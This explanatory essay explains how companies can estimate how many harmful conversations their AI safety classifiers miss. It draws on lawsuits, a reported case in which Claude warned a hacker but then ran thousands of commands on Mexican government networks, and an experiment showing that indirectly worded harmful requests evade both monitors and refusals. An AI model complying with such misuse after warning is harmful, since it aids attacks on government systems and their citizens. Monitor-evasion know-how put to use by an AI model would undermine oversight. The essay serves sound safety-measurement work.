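Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide in April 2025. His family later found thousands of his ChatGPT logs, according to Misaligned Mag's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025), and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint's claim that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content but scored the last image he uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says that it directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

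If the complaint is accurate, the classifier missed the image but flagged the surrounding conversations many times, so the larger failure would be in how OpenAI handled the flags. The threshold tuning that OpenAI said it was doing would also not fix a score of 0%, since no useful threshold is low enough to flag it.

OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, says in a letter to Canada's AI minister that automated systems detected the first account in June 2025. Staff reviewed and banned it but did not refer it to the police. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but that system did not identify the second account. O'Leary doesn't say whether that account contained any harmful conversations, so the safety classifier did not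 necessarily miss anything.

Outside researchers can find misuse from the victims' side. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the security firm Gambit found that a hacker had used Claude to break into the systems of Mexico's tax authority, electoral institute and several state governments. According to Gambit, Claude warned the hacker about malicious intent at first but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, stopped the activity and banned the accounts. The article does not say whether Anthropic's classifiers had already flagged those accounts.

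In another case, the person who complained was a victim of the user. IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says that she reported her stalker to OpenAI in November 2025, and that the company promised to investigate but never followed up. She also says that OpenAI's systems had already flagged his account and that a human reviewer had restored it. The suit therefore alleges a failure to act rather than a failure to detect.

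Of these four cases, only the image in the Raine suit is described as something a classifier failed to recognise, and that description is an allegation. The others could also involve misses, but outsiders can't tell without the company's records of what was flagged and when.

#### What a company can learn from reports

A company does have those records, so it can check whether its classifier had flagged each harmful conversation before the report arrived. Suppose it confirms 100 reports and finds that the classifier had already flagged 30 of the conversations. Recall is then 30% among reported cases, but it could be very different across all harmful conversations. If the company blocks most of the conversations it flags, those conversations do less damage and attract fewer complaints. Misses would then be overrepresented among the reported cases, and the 30% would be too low. It could also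 be too high if people mostly report blatant harm that is easy for a classifier to detect.

The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is and whether users expect an answer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form in September 2025 with an account posing as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. Its researchers held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders, and reported the 20 most harmful responses. OpenAI answered only one of the reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the reports it didn't answer, but users who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

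Lawsuits reveal other conversations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from a single week in October. The suits make many different claims, so counting them does little to estimate the number of misses. Private plaintiffs also need a serious injury, a lawyer and usually access to the conversations, so the cases that reach court are especially unrepresentative.

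### Why the proactive rate is not recall

Social media companies have long published a proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that the company found before anyone reported it. This rate looks like recall and depends on user reports.

Suppose 20,000 posts break the rules and the company removes 1,000 of them. Its classifier found 950 of those before any user reported them, and users reported the other 50 first. The proactive rate is 95% (950 out of 1,000). If the classifier flagged no other violations, its recall is 4.75% (950 out of 20,000). The proactive rate leaves out the 19,000 violations that nobody removed.

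A company can raise the proactive rate without catching more harmful posts. If it made reporting harder and removed only 10 posts after user reports, the rate would rise to 99% while recall stayed at 4.75%. An AI company that received no reports would have a proactive rate of 100%, no matter how many harmful conversations its classifier missed.

#### Facebook's two numbers

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to about 95% by November 2020, according to Kantor. Internal estimates that later leaked were far lower, but they measured something different, the share of hate speech views that came from posts removed by automated systems. In mid-2019, a senior engineer estimated this share at just 2% and thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change in strategy. In March 2021, another team estimated it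 at 3–5%. The Wall Street Journal reported these estimates in a story that appears in part in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*.

The documents also indicate that the proactive rate had risen partly because Facebook handled fewer complaints, after cutting the time reviewers spent on user reports of hate speech and making other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal noted that this made the technology look more successful in the public statistics.

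Facebook replied that critics were misreading both numbers. According to Daily Maverick, a Facebook spokesman said the leaked estimate covered only automatic removal and left out posts that Facebook showed to fewer people or removed after human review. The company declined to say what share of hate speech it demoted. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, gave a proactive rate of over 97% but conceded that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that people should judge Facebook by how much hate speech users see, which the company put at about 0.05% of views.

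The first objection is a good one, because a classifier may flag a post with too little confidence for automatic removal, and that post still counts as a catch when calculating recall. The classifiers' recall could therefore have been well above 3–5%. Counting views also gives widely seen posts more weight, whereas recall normally counts every post once. A post that Facebook removes within minutes gets few views, so the estimate may understate the share of posts removed unless the analysts allowed for the views that removal prevented.

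Even so, the leaked estimates are better evidence about misses than the proactive rate because they compare what the systems removed with all the hate speech on the platform. Rosen's preferred measure tracks users' exposure to hate speech, which matters more to them than recall. But a figure of 0.05% of views could result from good detection or from there being little hate speech to detect.

#### The rate since 2025

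In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on user reports for less serious violations and raised the thresholds of its automated systems. Meta reports that the proactive share then fell in a range of policy areas, while the prevalence of most kinds of violation barely changed. Raising a threshold can't increase recall, so recall probably fell for the affected violations, but neither figure measures the drop.

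Removals of hateful content on Facebook fell significantly, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Part of that drop reflects a change in what counts as a violation, because Meta had rewritten its rules to allow some posts that it used to ban.

Meta still publishes proactive rates. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The overview of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% for enforcement on Facebook and prevalence figures for some violations, but no recall figure.

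### Planting known harmful conversations

A company can create conversations that it knows are harmful, send them through the live system mixed with ordinary traffic, and count how many the classifier flags. Any planted conversation that isn't flagged is a known miss. If the company plants 500 and the classifier flags 400, recall on the planted conversations is 80%.

Planting examples in live traffic tests the system that users face, unlike a laboratory benchmark. It could expose a classifier that was down for an hour, one that never received messages from a new app, or one that read only the start of long conversations. The company needs a hidden record of which conversations it planted, so that staff don't call the police over a fictional threat. If reviewers don't know which ones are planted, the test can also show how often they dismiss a correct flag.

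The 80% applies only to the mix of examples the company planted, which may not match real traffic. For example, the company might have planted 400 threats of violence and 100 requests for help with fraud, even though fraud is the more common of the two in real traffic.

| | Planted | Flagged | Recall | Harmful conversations in real traffic | Flagged at the same recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 400 | 360 | 90% | 800 | 720 |
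| Fraud | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1,200 | 480 |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 80% | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) |

Recall within each category is the same in the planted and real conversations, but overall recall drops from 80% to 60% because the classifier is worse at detecting fraud, which makes up a larger share of the real harm. Reweighting corrects for this by multiplying each category's recall by its share of real harm and adding the results: 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% = 60%.

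The company doesn't know those shares, and it can't take them directly from its flags. In this example, threats make up 60% of the correct flags but only 40% of the harmful conversations, because the classifier catches a larger share of them. Weighting by shares of the correct flags would give a recall of 70%. The company can instead divide the number of correct flags in each category by the recall it measured for that category. That gives 720 / 0.9 = 800 threats and 480 / 0.4 = 1,200 fraud conversations, which are the correct totals.

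This method assumes that the planted conversations are as hard to detect as the real ones in the same category. If real fraudsters were subtler and the classifier caught only 20% of their conversations, the 480 correct flags would imply 2,400 fraud conversations. Overall recall would then be 38%, although the test results would be the same. The estimate also varies by chance. With 40 of 100 planted fraud conversations flagged, a 95% confidence interval for fraud recall runs from about 31% to 50%. That uncertainty alone means overall recall could be anywhere from 51% to 68%.

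Even real conversations can be unrealistically easy or hard for the classifier to catch. A company's stock of confirmed harmful conversations comes largely from past flags, and a classifier that flagged a conversation last month will usually flag it again. Conversations found through reports are a useful addition but have the biases described above. If the company selects only past misses, the test will understate recall.

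Synthetic conversations give the company more control. Markov and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to generate training texts about self-harm, with prompts that varied the narrator, the type of text and the quality of writing. One example prompt banned the phrase "self-harm" so that a classifier could not recognise the text by that phrase alone. The same approach could produce a varied set of conversations to plant.

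Their results also suggest caution about synthetic text. They trained classifiers on different data and tested each on live traffic. The score they used combines precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For hateful content, it was 0.417 with about 90,000 public texts and 0.551 with 69,000 synthetic texts added. Adding another 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised it to 0.843. The synthetic texts were mainly meant to correct biases rather than to imitate users, and the experiment concerned training rather than testing. Still, the last increase suggests that live traffic contained a lot that the public and synthetic texts did not, so a classifier could do well on planted texts of that kind and still miss much of the real harm.

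Planted conversations are more dependable for tracking changes. If the company plants the same 500 conversations every month and the number flagged falls from 400 to 300, something in the classifier or the surrounding system has changed. If the number stays steady, the classifier may still be missing more of the real harmful conversations, for example because users have adopted new wording that the planted set doesn't include.

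## Estimating recall from the overlap between two detectors

The harmful conversations that one detector finds can be used to test another. Suppose a model judge searches a company's traffic, and reviewers confirm that 1,000 of the conversations it flags are harmful. If the safety classifier had flagged 800 of those, its recall appears to be 80%. Unlike planted conversations, these came from real users, and nobody had to read a large random sample to find them. But the 80% applies to all harmful conversations only if the classifier does equally well on the ones the judge missed.

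### Capture-recapture

Ecologists call this method capture-recapture. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and then catch a second group. The tagged share of the second group estimates the share of the whole population caught the first time. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) lists other uses, such as estimating the number of faults in a large program. *A Capture-Recapture Approach for Estimation of Detection Probabilities in Aerial Surveys* (Maxim, Harrington and Kennedy, 1981) uses it to estimate how often observers detect objects from the air when nobody knows what is on the ground.

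If detector A finds *a* truly harmful conversations, detector B finds *b*, and both find *m* of the same ones, then

estimated total = a × b / m, and estimated recall of A = m / b.

The classifier from the worked example correctly flagged 1,200 conversations, and the judge had 1,000 confirmed finds, 800 of which the classifier had also flagged. The estimated total is 1,200 × 1,000 / 800, or 1,500 harmful conversations. The classifier's estimated recall is 80% (800 of the judge's 1,000), and the judge's is 67% (800 of the classifier's 1,200). Together they found 1,400, so the estimate implies that there are 100 harmful conversations neither found.

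Suppose there are also 1,000 harmful conversations that neither detector can recognise, perhaps because they use a code word that neither has learned. The three counts stay the same, so the estimate does too.

| Harmful conversations that neither can recognise | True total | True recall of A | Estimated recall of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 80% | 80% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 60% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 2,500 | 48% | 80% |

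A larger sample doesn't correct for blind spots that the detectors share. If one detector catches 800 of the 1,000 harmful conversations that the other found, a 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 77% to 82%. This interval excludes the true recall in the last two rows of the table because it allows only for chance.

#### What the estimate assumes

This method works only if every flag it counts is correct. Suppose the company skips the review and compares raw flags, 3,000 from the classifier and 2,500 from the judge. If the two share their 800 correct flags and 100 false alarms, the classifier's recall appears to be 36% (900 out of 2,500). If they instead share 1,400 false alarms, perhaps because both flag the same lurid fiction, it appears to be 88% (2,200 out of 2,500). Reviewers therefore have to check the flags from both detectors, which is still far less work than reading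 unflagged traffic. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* analyses the equivalent medical design, in which doctors apply two tests and check for the disease only in people with at least one positive result.

The method also assumes conditional independence, meaning that each detector is equally likely to catch a truly harmful conversation whether or not the other catches it. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* states a related assumption, that every member of the population is equally likely to be captured. If some harmful conversations are easier for both detectors to catch than others, their catches will overlap more than chance would predict, even if the detectors have nothing else in common.

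Suppose there are 1,000 blatant and 1,000 subtle harmful conversations, and two detectors each catch 90% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones, with unrelated errors within each group. Each detector catches 1,100 of the 2,000 conversations, so its true recall is 55%. Both catch 810 of the blatant conversations and 40 of the subtle ones, so the estimated recall is 850 / 1,100, or 77%.

Only one of the detectors needs to give every harmful conversation the same chance of being found. If B is a group of careful people reading a random sample, the harmful conversations they find are representative of all those in the traffic, so m / b is a sound estimate of the classifier's recall, whatever kinds of harm the classifier tends to miss.

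#### The direction of the error

Let r<sub>A</sub> and r<sub>B</sub> be the true recalls, and let c be the share of harmful conversations that both detectors catch, minus the share they would both catch under independence (r<sub>A</sub> × r<sub>B</sub>). The method then estimates A's recall as

m / b = r<sub>A</sub> + c / r<sub>B</sub>.

If the detectors tend to catch the same conversations, c is positive and the estimate is too high. In the last row of the table, A's recall is 48%, B's is 40%, and 32% of harmful conversations are caught by both. If the detectors were independent, that overlap would be 19.2%, so c is 12.8 percentage points. Dividing c by B's recall of 0.4 gives an error of 32 points, so the estimate of A's recall is 80% instead of 48%.

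The overlap can also lead us to underestimate recall. Suppose there are 2,000 harmful conversations, and the classifier specialises in explicit threats while the judge is better at detecting fraud. The classifier finds 1,200 and the judge finds 1,000, as before, but they have only 400 in common. The classifier's estimated recall is 400/1,000, or 40%, although its true recall is 60%. Positive correlation between the detectors seems more likely when both read the text of a conversation, because disguised or ambiguous harm is hard for both to detect.

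### Latent-class models

Capture-recapture relies on people to remove the false alarms. Latent-class models estimate the false alarms along with the misses, so they can in principle work from raw flags alone. The latent (hidden) class is whether a conversation is truly harmful or harmless. The analyst looks for the prevalence and error rates that best explain how often each combination of flags occurs.

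Two detectors produce four outcomes: both flag, only A flags, only B flags or neither does. The shares of these outcomes add up to 100%, so only three can vary freely. Three shares are not enough to determine the five unknowns: the prevalence, two recalls and two false-positive rates (the share of harmless conversations that each detector flags). Many different sets of values therefore fit the data equally well.

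| Design | Free frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two detectors, two populations, same error rates in both | 6 | 6 |
| Three detectors, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four detectors, one population | 15 | 9 |

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, use this count of unknowns and frequencies to organise the medical literature. Capture-recapture fits the same scheme. Goldberg and Wittes applied it to breast cancer screening by mammography and physical examination, and set both false-positive rates to zero, which leaves three unknowns for three frequencies.

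#### Two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if the analyst has two populations in which the disease is not equally common. In each population, the share of people who test positive on both is

r<sub>A</sub> × r<sub>B</sub> × p + f<sub>A</sub> × f<sub>B</sub> × (1 − p),

where p is the prevalence and f<sub>A</sub> and f<sub>B</sub> are the false-positive rates. The other outcomes have similar formulas. A second population adds three frequencies but only one unknown, its own prevalence, as long as the tests have the same error rates in both.

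Extreme cases show why this works. Where almost nobody has the disease, each test's rate of positive results is close to its false-positive rate. Where almost everyone has it, each test's rate of negative results is close to its miss rate. Hui and Walter's equations extend this reasoning to less extreme populations. The equations always have a second solution that swaps sick and healthy, which the analyst rules out by assuming that the tests do better than chance.

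Hui and Walter's example compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, in 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and the estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by a bacterial culture, the measured miss rates were 3.0% for the Mantoux and 3.3% for the Tine. The agreement is encouraging, though the culture results came from the same study that supplied the sanatorium data. It is also a little surprising, because Hui and Walter recommend tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both of theirs were skin tests.

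A company would struggle to find two suitable populations. Suppose it uses ordinary traffic, where 0.2% of conversations are harmful, and traffic from accounts with earlier violations, where half are. Each detector catches 80% of the harmful conversations from those accounts, which tend to be blatant, but only 50% of those in ordinary traffic. Each wrongly flags well under 1% of harmless conversations. The equations then give a recall of about 80% for both detectors and a prevalence of about 0.08% in ordinary traffic, less than half the true figure. This happens because nearly all the evidence about misses comes from the accounts with earlier violations, and the method applies the same recall to both populations.

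Medicine has the same problem. Walter and Irwig mention mammography, whose accuracy may change with age because breast tissue changes, and a test for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis that probably misses fewer cases where infections are heavier. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a model judges records of AI agents' work, its error rates can depend on the records, so rates measured on one agent can't in general be applied to another.

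#### Three or more detectors

With three detectors, a single population supplies enough frequencies to estimate the prevalence and each detector's error rates. Walter and Irwig illustrate this with three radiologists who looked for thickening of the lung lining in X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. The model estimated a prevalence of 5.4% and miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25%. Taking the majority opinion as the truth would have given lower miss rates of 15%, 25% and 16%, because a majority vote counts a worker as healthy when two radiologists miss the thickening.

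These estimates were very imprecise. The first radiologist's miss rate had a standard error of 11 percentage points, so his recall could have been anywhere from about 55% to 98%. Every miss rate was estimated from only the 90 or so men who had the condition. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a company would need about 45,000 conversations to have that many harmful ones.

The usual way to fit such a model is a procedure that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, in a study of five anaesthetists who rated patients' fitness for surgery. It starts with a rough guess about each patient's true state, such as the majority opinion. It estimates each rater's error rates from these guesses, then uses those rates to improve the guesses, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. The procedure never compares a rating with the truth, so its estimates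 can be wrong if the raters make the same mistakes.

### Dependence between tests

The standard versions of all these models assume conditional independence. Walter and Irwig call this assumption convenient but often dubious, since clinicians with similar training are likely to misjudge the same patients. When errors are positively correlated, the raters agree more than independence would predict. This extra agreement makes them look more accurate than they are, so the model underestimates their miss rates. In 1985, Vacek reached the same conclusion about Hui and Walter's method, and found that the estimated prevalence can be too high or too low.

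With three raters, correlated errors between two of them can make the third look worse than it is. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) reports this result from a study of dependent errors. A company that compared its classifier with two judges built on the same language model could have this problem. When both judges made the same mistake, the analysis would count the classifier's disagreement as an error.

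Some dependence between the detectors biases the recall estimate only slightly. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) reports simulations in which a hidden patient trait affected how easily both tests detected the disease. Ignoring the dependence generally caused only a small bias, even when the trait had a moderate effect. The bias is also small for two detectors that each catch 70% of blatant harmful conversations and 50% of subtle ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the estimated recall is 62% and the true recall is 60%. The dependence is greatest when a trait with two values strongly affects both tests, as happens when some conversations contain harm that neither detector can recognise.

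Analysts can add the dependence to the model, but each correlation is another unknown to estimate. According to *Bayesian approaches to modeling the conditional dependence between multiple diagnostic tests* (2001), standard methods then need at least four tests. For studies with fewer, the paper offers a Bayesian method that uses prior beliefs about the error rates to supply the missing information, so the result depends partly on those beliefs. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae*, a study of a pig disease, warns that latent-class estimates always depend to some extent on the model that produced them.

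It is better to choose detectors that work differently. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used four tests for an infection in sheep and goats. It did not assume that two tests measuring the same biological process were independent of each other, but did assume that they were independent of the other two. At an AI company, a classifier and a model judge both read the transcript, whereas victim reports and unusual payment patterns come from a different source. Those signals also miss harmful conversations, but are less likely to miss the same ones as the classifier.

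Dependence also reduces the benefit of running two detectors together, as Stryhn, Lind and colleagues (2000) show in *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases*. Detectors with recalls of 60% and 50% would together catch 80% of the harm if they were independent, but only 70% if both caught the same 40%.

### Two moderation tools on public chat logs

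Companies rarely publish the overlap between their detectors, but the figures are available for *WildChat*, a public collection of about a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by giving people free access to ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish their conversations. They ran both Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, and OpenAI's moderation classifier on every user message and every reply. The first four rows of the table give their results, and the last three apply the capture-recapture formulas to them.

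| | User messages | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| Flagged by OpenAI's classifier | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| Flagged by both | 3.73% | 2.50% |
| Flagged by at least one | 10.46% | 6.58% |
| Estimated share that is toxic | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Estimated recall of Detoxify | 62% | 48% |
| Estimated recall of OpenAI's classifier | 46% | 64% |

On these figures, both tools missed about 2.7% of user messages that were toxic, or roughly 70,000 messages. There are several reasons not to believe the estimate.

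One problem is that the flags are unconfirmed. Zhao and colleagues checked examples that only one tool had flagged and found that most were truly toxic, but they give no percentage. The user-message figures also fit a prevalence of 9%, with recalls of 72% for Detoxify and 57% for OpenAI's classifier and false-positive rates of 1.8% and 1.0%. In that case, about 63% of the messages flagged by only one tool would be toxic, which is consistent with "most". Both solutions assume conditional independence, and because there are three frequencies and five unknowns, we can't tell from the data which is right.

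The tools may also use different definitions of toxicity. Of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged, 88.5% were sexual. If Detoxify also flags swearing that OpenAI's policy allows, OpenAI's classifier correctly passes those messages, but the formula counts them as misses. Its estimated recall of 46% would then partly reflect a difference in policy. The pattern list and moderation classifier that Zeng and colleagues compared on LMSYS-Chat-1M had little overlap for this reason. Zhao and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1. A higher threshold would have changed all the estimates.

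User messages and chatbot replies can serve as the two populations in Hui and Walter's method. But solving the method's equations with the WildChat figures gives Detoxify a recall of about 125% and a negative false-positive rate, which are both impossible. With more than 2.6 million exchanges, chance can't explain this result, so at least one of the method's assumptions must be wrong.

The assumption of constant error rates is open to doubt. Detoxify flagged more user messages than OpenAI's classifier did, but fewer replies. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same reversal in 142,808 publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages and 1.6% of replies, while OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.9% and 3.2%. Two tools that measured the same thing with constant error rates could produce this reversal only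 if one had both a lower recall and a higher false-positive rate than the other, or if each had an advantage at a different prevalence. It seems more likely that each tool responds differently to how people write and how chatbots write.

Shared blind spots would make the recall estimate too high, whereas false alarms and differing definitions would make it too low. *ToxicChat* (2023) tested existing toxicity tools on about 5,000 real exchanges with a chatbot and found that they did poorly, because toxicity in chats differs from toxicity on social media. If both tools miss jailbreak prompts, for example, WildChat contains more toxicity than the formula suggests. Because there are errors in both directions, the true recall could be above or below 46%.

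### Language models as the detectors

A company can easily get three or more labels for every conversation by asking several language models. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) argue that conditional independence is hard to defend for these labels, because models share training data, benchmarks and methods. They reanalyse 1,000 texts that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 had labelled as toxic or not. Experts had also labelled the texts, so each model's true recall is known.

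Chen and colleagues publish how often each combination of these labels occurred, which is enough to solve a latent-class model, though they don't fit one themselves. The last column below gives the solution assuming conditional independence.

| | Recall against expert labels | Recall from the latent-class model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 97% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66% | 87% |
| Claude-2 | 35% | 43% |

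The latent-class model overestimates all three recalls and estimates the prevalence at 51%, when 65% of the texts were toxic. It also reproduces the published frequencies almost exactly, so checking the fit would not reveal the error. The estimates are wrong because the three models tended to miss the same texts. According to the expert labels, all three missed the same 14.2% of the toxic texts, compared with about 4.5% if their errors had been independent. The latent-class model cannot identify those texts and counts nearly all of them as harmless. Today's models would probably miss fewer, but better judges can still make the same mistakes as each other.

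Chen and colleagues prove that, without any assumption about dependence, the labels alone are compatible with every prevalence from 0% to 100%. The models' labels could be unrelated to the truth, with each combination of labels as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. The observed frequencies would then be the same at every prevalence. Assuming that toxic texts get at least as many toxic labels as harmless texts do doesn't rule this out, because the numbers could still be equal.

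Asking one model the same question many times is cheaper, but it can't reveal harm that the model never recognises. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) proposes a latent-class model for such repeated and correlated ratings. The method requires only that the language model accept correct items more often than incorrect ones, which is a weaker condition than majority voting needs. The smallest language model in the study accepted 79% of incorrect answers and about 88% of correct ones, so a majority vote over its ratings would usually accept incorrect answers too. The latent-class model can still use the difference between those rates, though a small difference makes it harder to determine which answers are correct.

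*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) recommends testing for dependence before relying on the judges' combined labels. Analysts can start with a model that assumes independence and look for agreement between judges that it doesn't explain. If they find any, they can try models that link the judges' errors, and use a small labelled sample to decide how complex a model is justified. These tests need at least four judges, because with three, as in the toxicity example, fitting the simple model takes all the observed frequencies and leaves none to test it against. Walter and Irwig also warn that the tests may miss real dependence even with four or more.

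### What the overlap can still establish

Some conclusions hold no matter how dependent the detectors are. In the capture-recapture example, the classifier found 1,200 confirmed harmful conversations, and the classifier and the judge together found 1,400, so the classifier's recall is at most 1,200 / 1,400, or 86%. The classifier also found 1.2 times as many as the judge, so its recall is 1.2 times the judge's, however many harmful conversations there are in total. A company choosing between two classifiers may need only the ratio of their recalls.

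A lower limit requires outside information. Chen and colleagues derive limits on prevalence from minimum values for a detector's recall and specificity (the share of harmless items that it correctly passes). If a detector marks a share w of all items, its recall is at least s and its specificity at least t, then

(w + t − 1) / t ≤ prevalence ≤ w / s.

In the toxicity data, GPT-4 labeled 56.2% of the texts toxic, with a recall of 79.5% and a specificity of 87.1%. The prevalence must therefore lie between 50% and 71%, or between 47% and 74% after allowing for uncertainty in those two rates. Both ranges include the true value of 65%. Adding the other two models' labels did not narrow the range. Keeping only the number of toxic labels for each text, and not which model gave them, would have widened it to between 35% and 73%.

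The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the classifier's recall. Suppose a labelled sample of live traffic shows that the judge catches at least half of all harmful conversations. Since the judge has 1,000 confirmed finds, there are at most 2,000 harmful conversations in total. The classifier correctly flagged 1,200 of them, so its recall is at least 60%. Together with the upper limit, this gives a range of 60–86% without assuming independence. If the sample could show only that the judge catches at least a quarter, the lower limit would fall to 30%.

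## Experiments on whether detectors miss the same conversations

Capture-recapture and latent-class models overestimate recall when detectors tend to miss the same harmful conversations. Researchers can measure how often that happens by running several detectors on requests already known to be harmful and counting the requests they miss together, which they can't do with live traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) did this with seven detectors and also recorded which requests the assistant would have refused anyway.

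### One request in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, rewrite them so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. The three versions ask for the same thing but differ in how openly they state the aim. Two Claude models checked every set of three, and two people reviewed a sample of 100 sets. One reviewer thought the intent was the same in 97 sets and the other in all 100. They rated the indirect version the least explicit in 88 and 83 sets respectively, but often rated the direct version more explicit than the blunt one. Comparisons between the indirect version and the other two are therefore the most reliable.

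Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. A user normally gets one reply, so these counts overstate how often a single attempt would succeed.

Four of the seven detectors are text guards, language models that label a request safe or unsafe. Two are probes, small classifiers that read Gemma's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request). The last, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat.

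### Recall on refused and answered requests

Every detector caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma refused than of those it answered. For the indirect versions, recall was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high on refused requests.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (text) | 0.70 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (text) | 0.85 | 55% | 26% | 2.1 |
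| WildGuard (text) | 0.96 | 63% | 47% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (text) | 0.86 | 63% | 55% | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% | 2.8 |

The ratio of 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard is compatible with no difference at all, but its ratio for direct requests was 2.0.

AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Five of the seven detectors reached at least 0.85 on indirect requests, and all seven reached at least 0.94 on direct and blunt ones. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on indirect requests but caught only 22% of the answered ones. The two figures can differ this much because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too much harmless traffic,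 and because it combines refused and answered requests.

A detector might do worse on answered requests because Gemma answers the milder ones. To check this, Karne first split the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. Over the four text guards together, recall was higher on refused requests in every category, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Karne then looked at the 344 requests that Gemma refused in the blunt version but answered in a softer one, which holds the request itself constant. The text guards missed between 153 and 321 of these, and the other three detectors missed 259 to 270. Two automated graders both found at least one harmful answer for 297 of the 344.

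A threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts is also loose for live traffic, where harm is rare. When Karne tightened the thresholds to flag only 0.1% of them, the best detector missed 298 of the 344 requests and Qwen3Guard missed all of them.

The assistant's refusals act as another safeguard, and these results show that the two safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. Of the 647 direct requests, Llama Guard 3 missed 23% and Gemma answered 11%. If these failures were independent, about 16 requests would have gotten past both, but about 46 did. Recall over all harmful requests can therefore make a detector look much more useful than it is. Llama Guard 3 caught 77% of the direct requests, but only 35% of those that Gemma answered.

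We don't know how far these results apply to a deployed assistant. Karne used single English prompts from benchmarks, and the guards saw only the prompt, whereas a company's classifier may also read the reply. Most of the experiment used one target model, though a repeat with Qwen3-32B gave similar results, with ratios of 1.0 to 3.4 for the text guards on indirect requests. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the indirect versions and 99% of the blunt ones, so its recall in live traffic would depend heavily on how bluntly real users phrase harmful requests, which we also don't know.

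### Stacking detectors

Companies often run several detectors, hoping one will catch what another misses. Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven detectors on the 344 requests, counting a request as caught if either detector flagged it.

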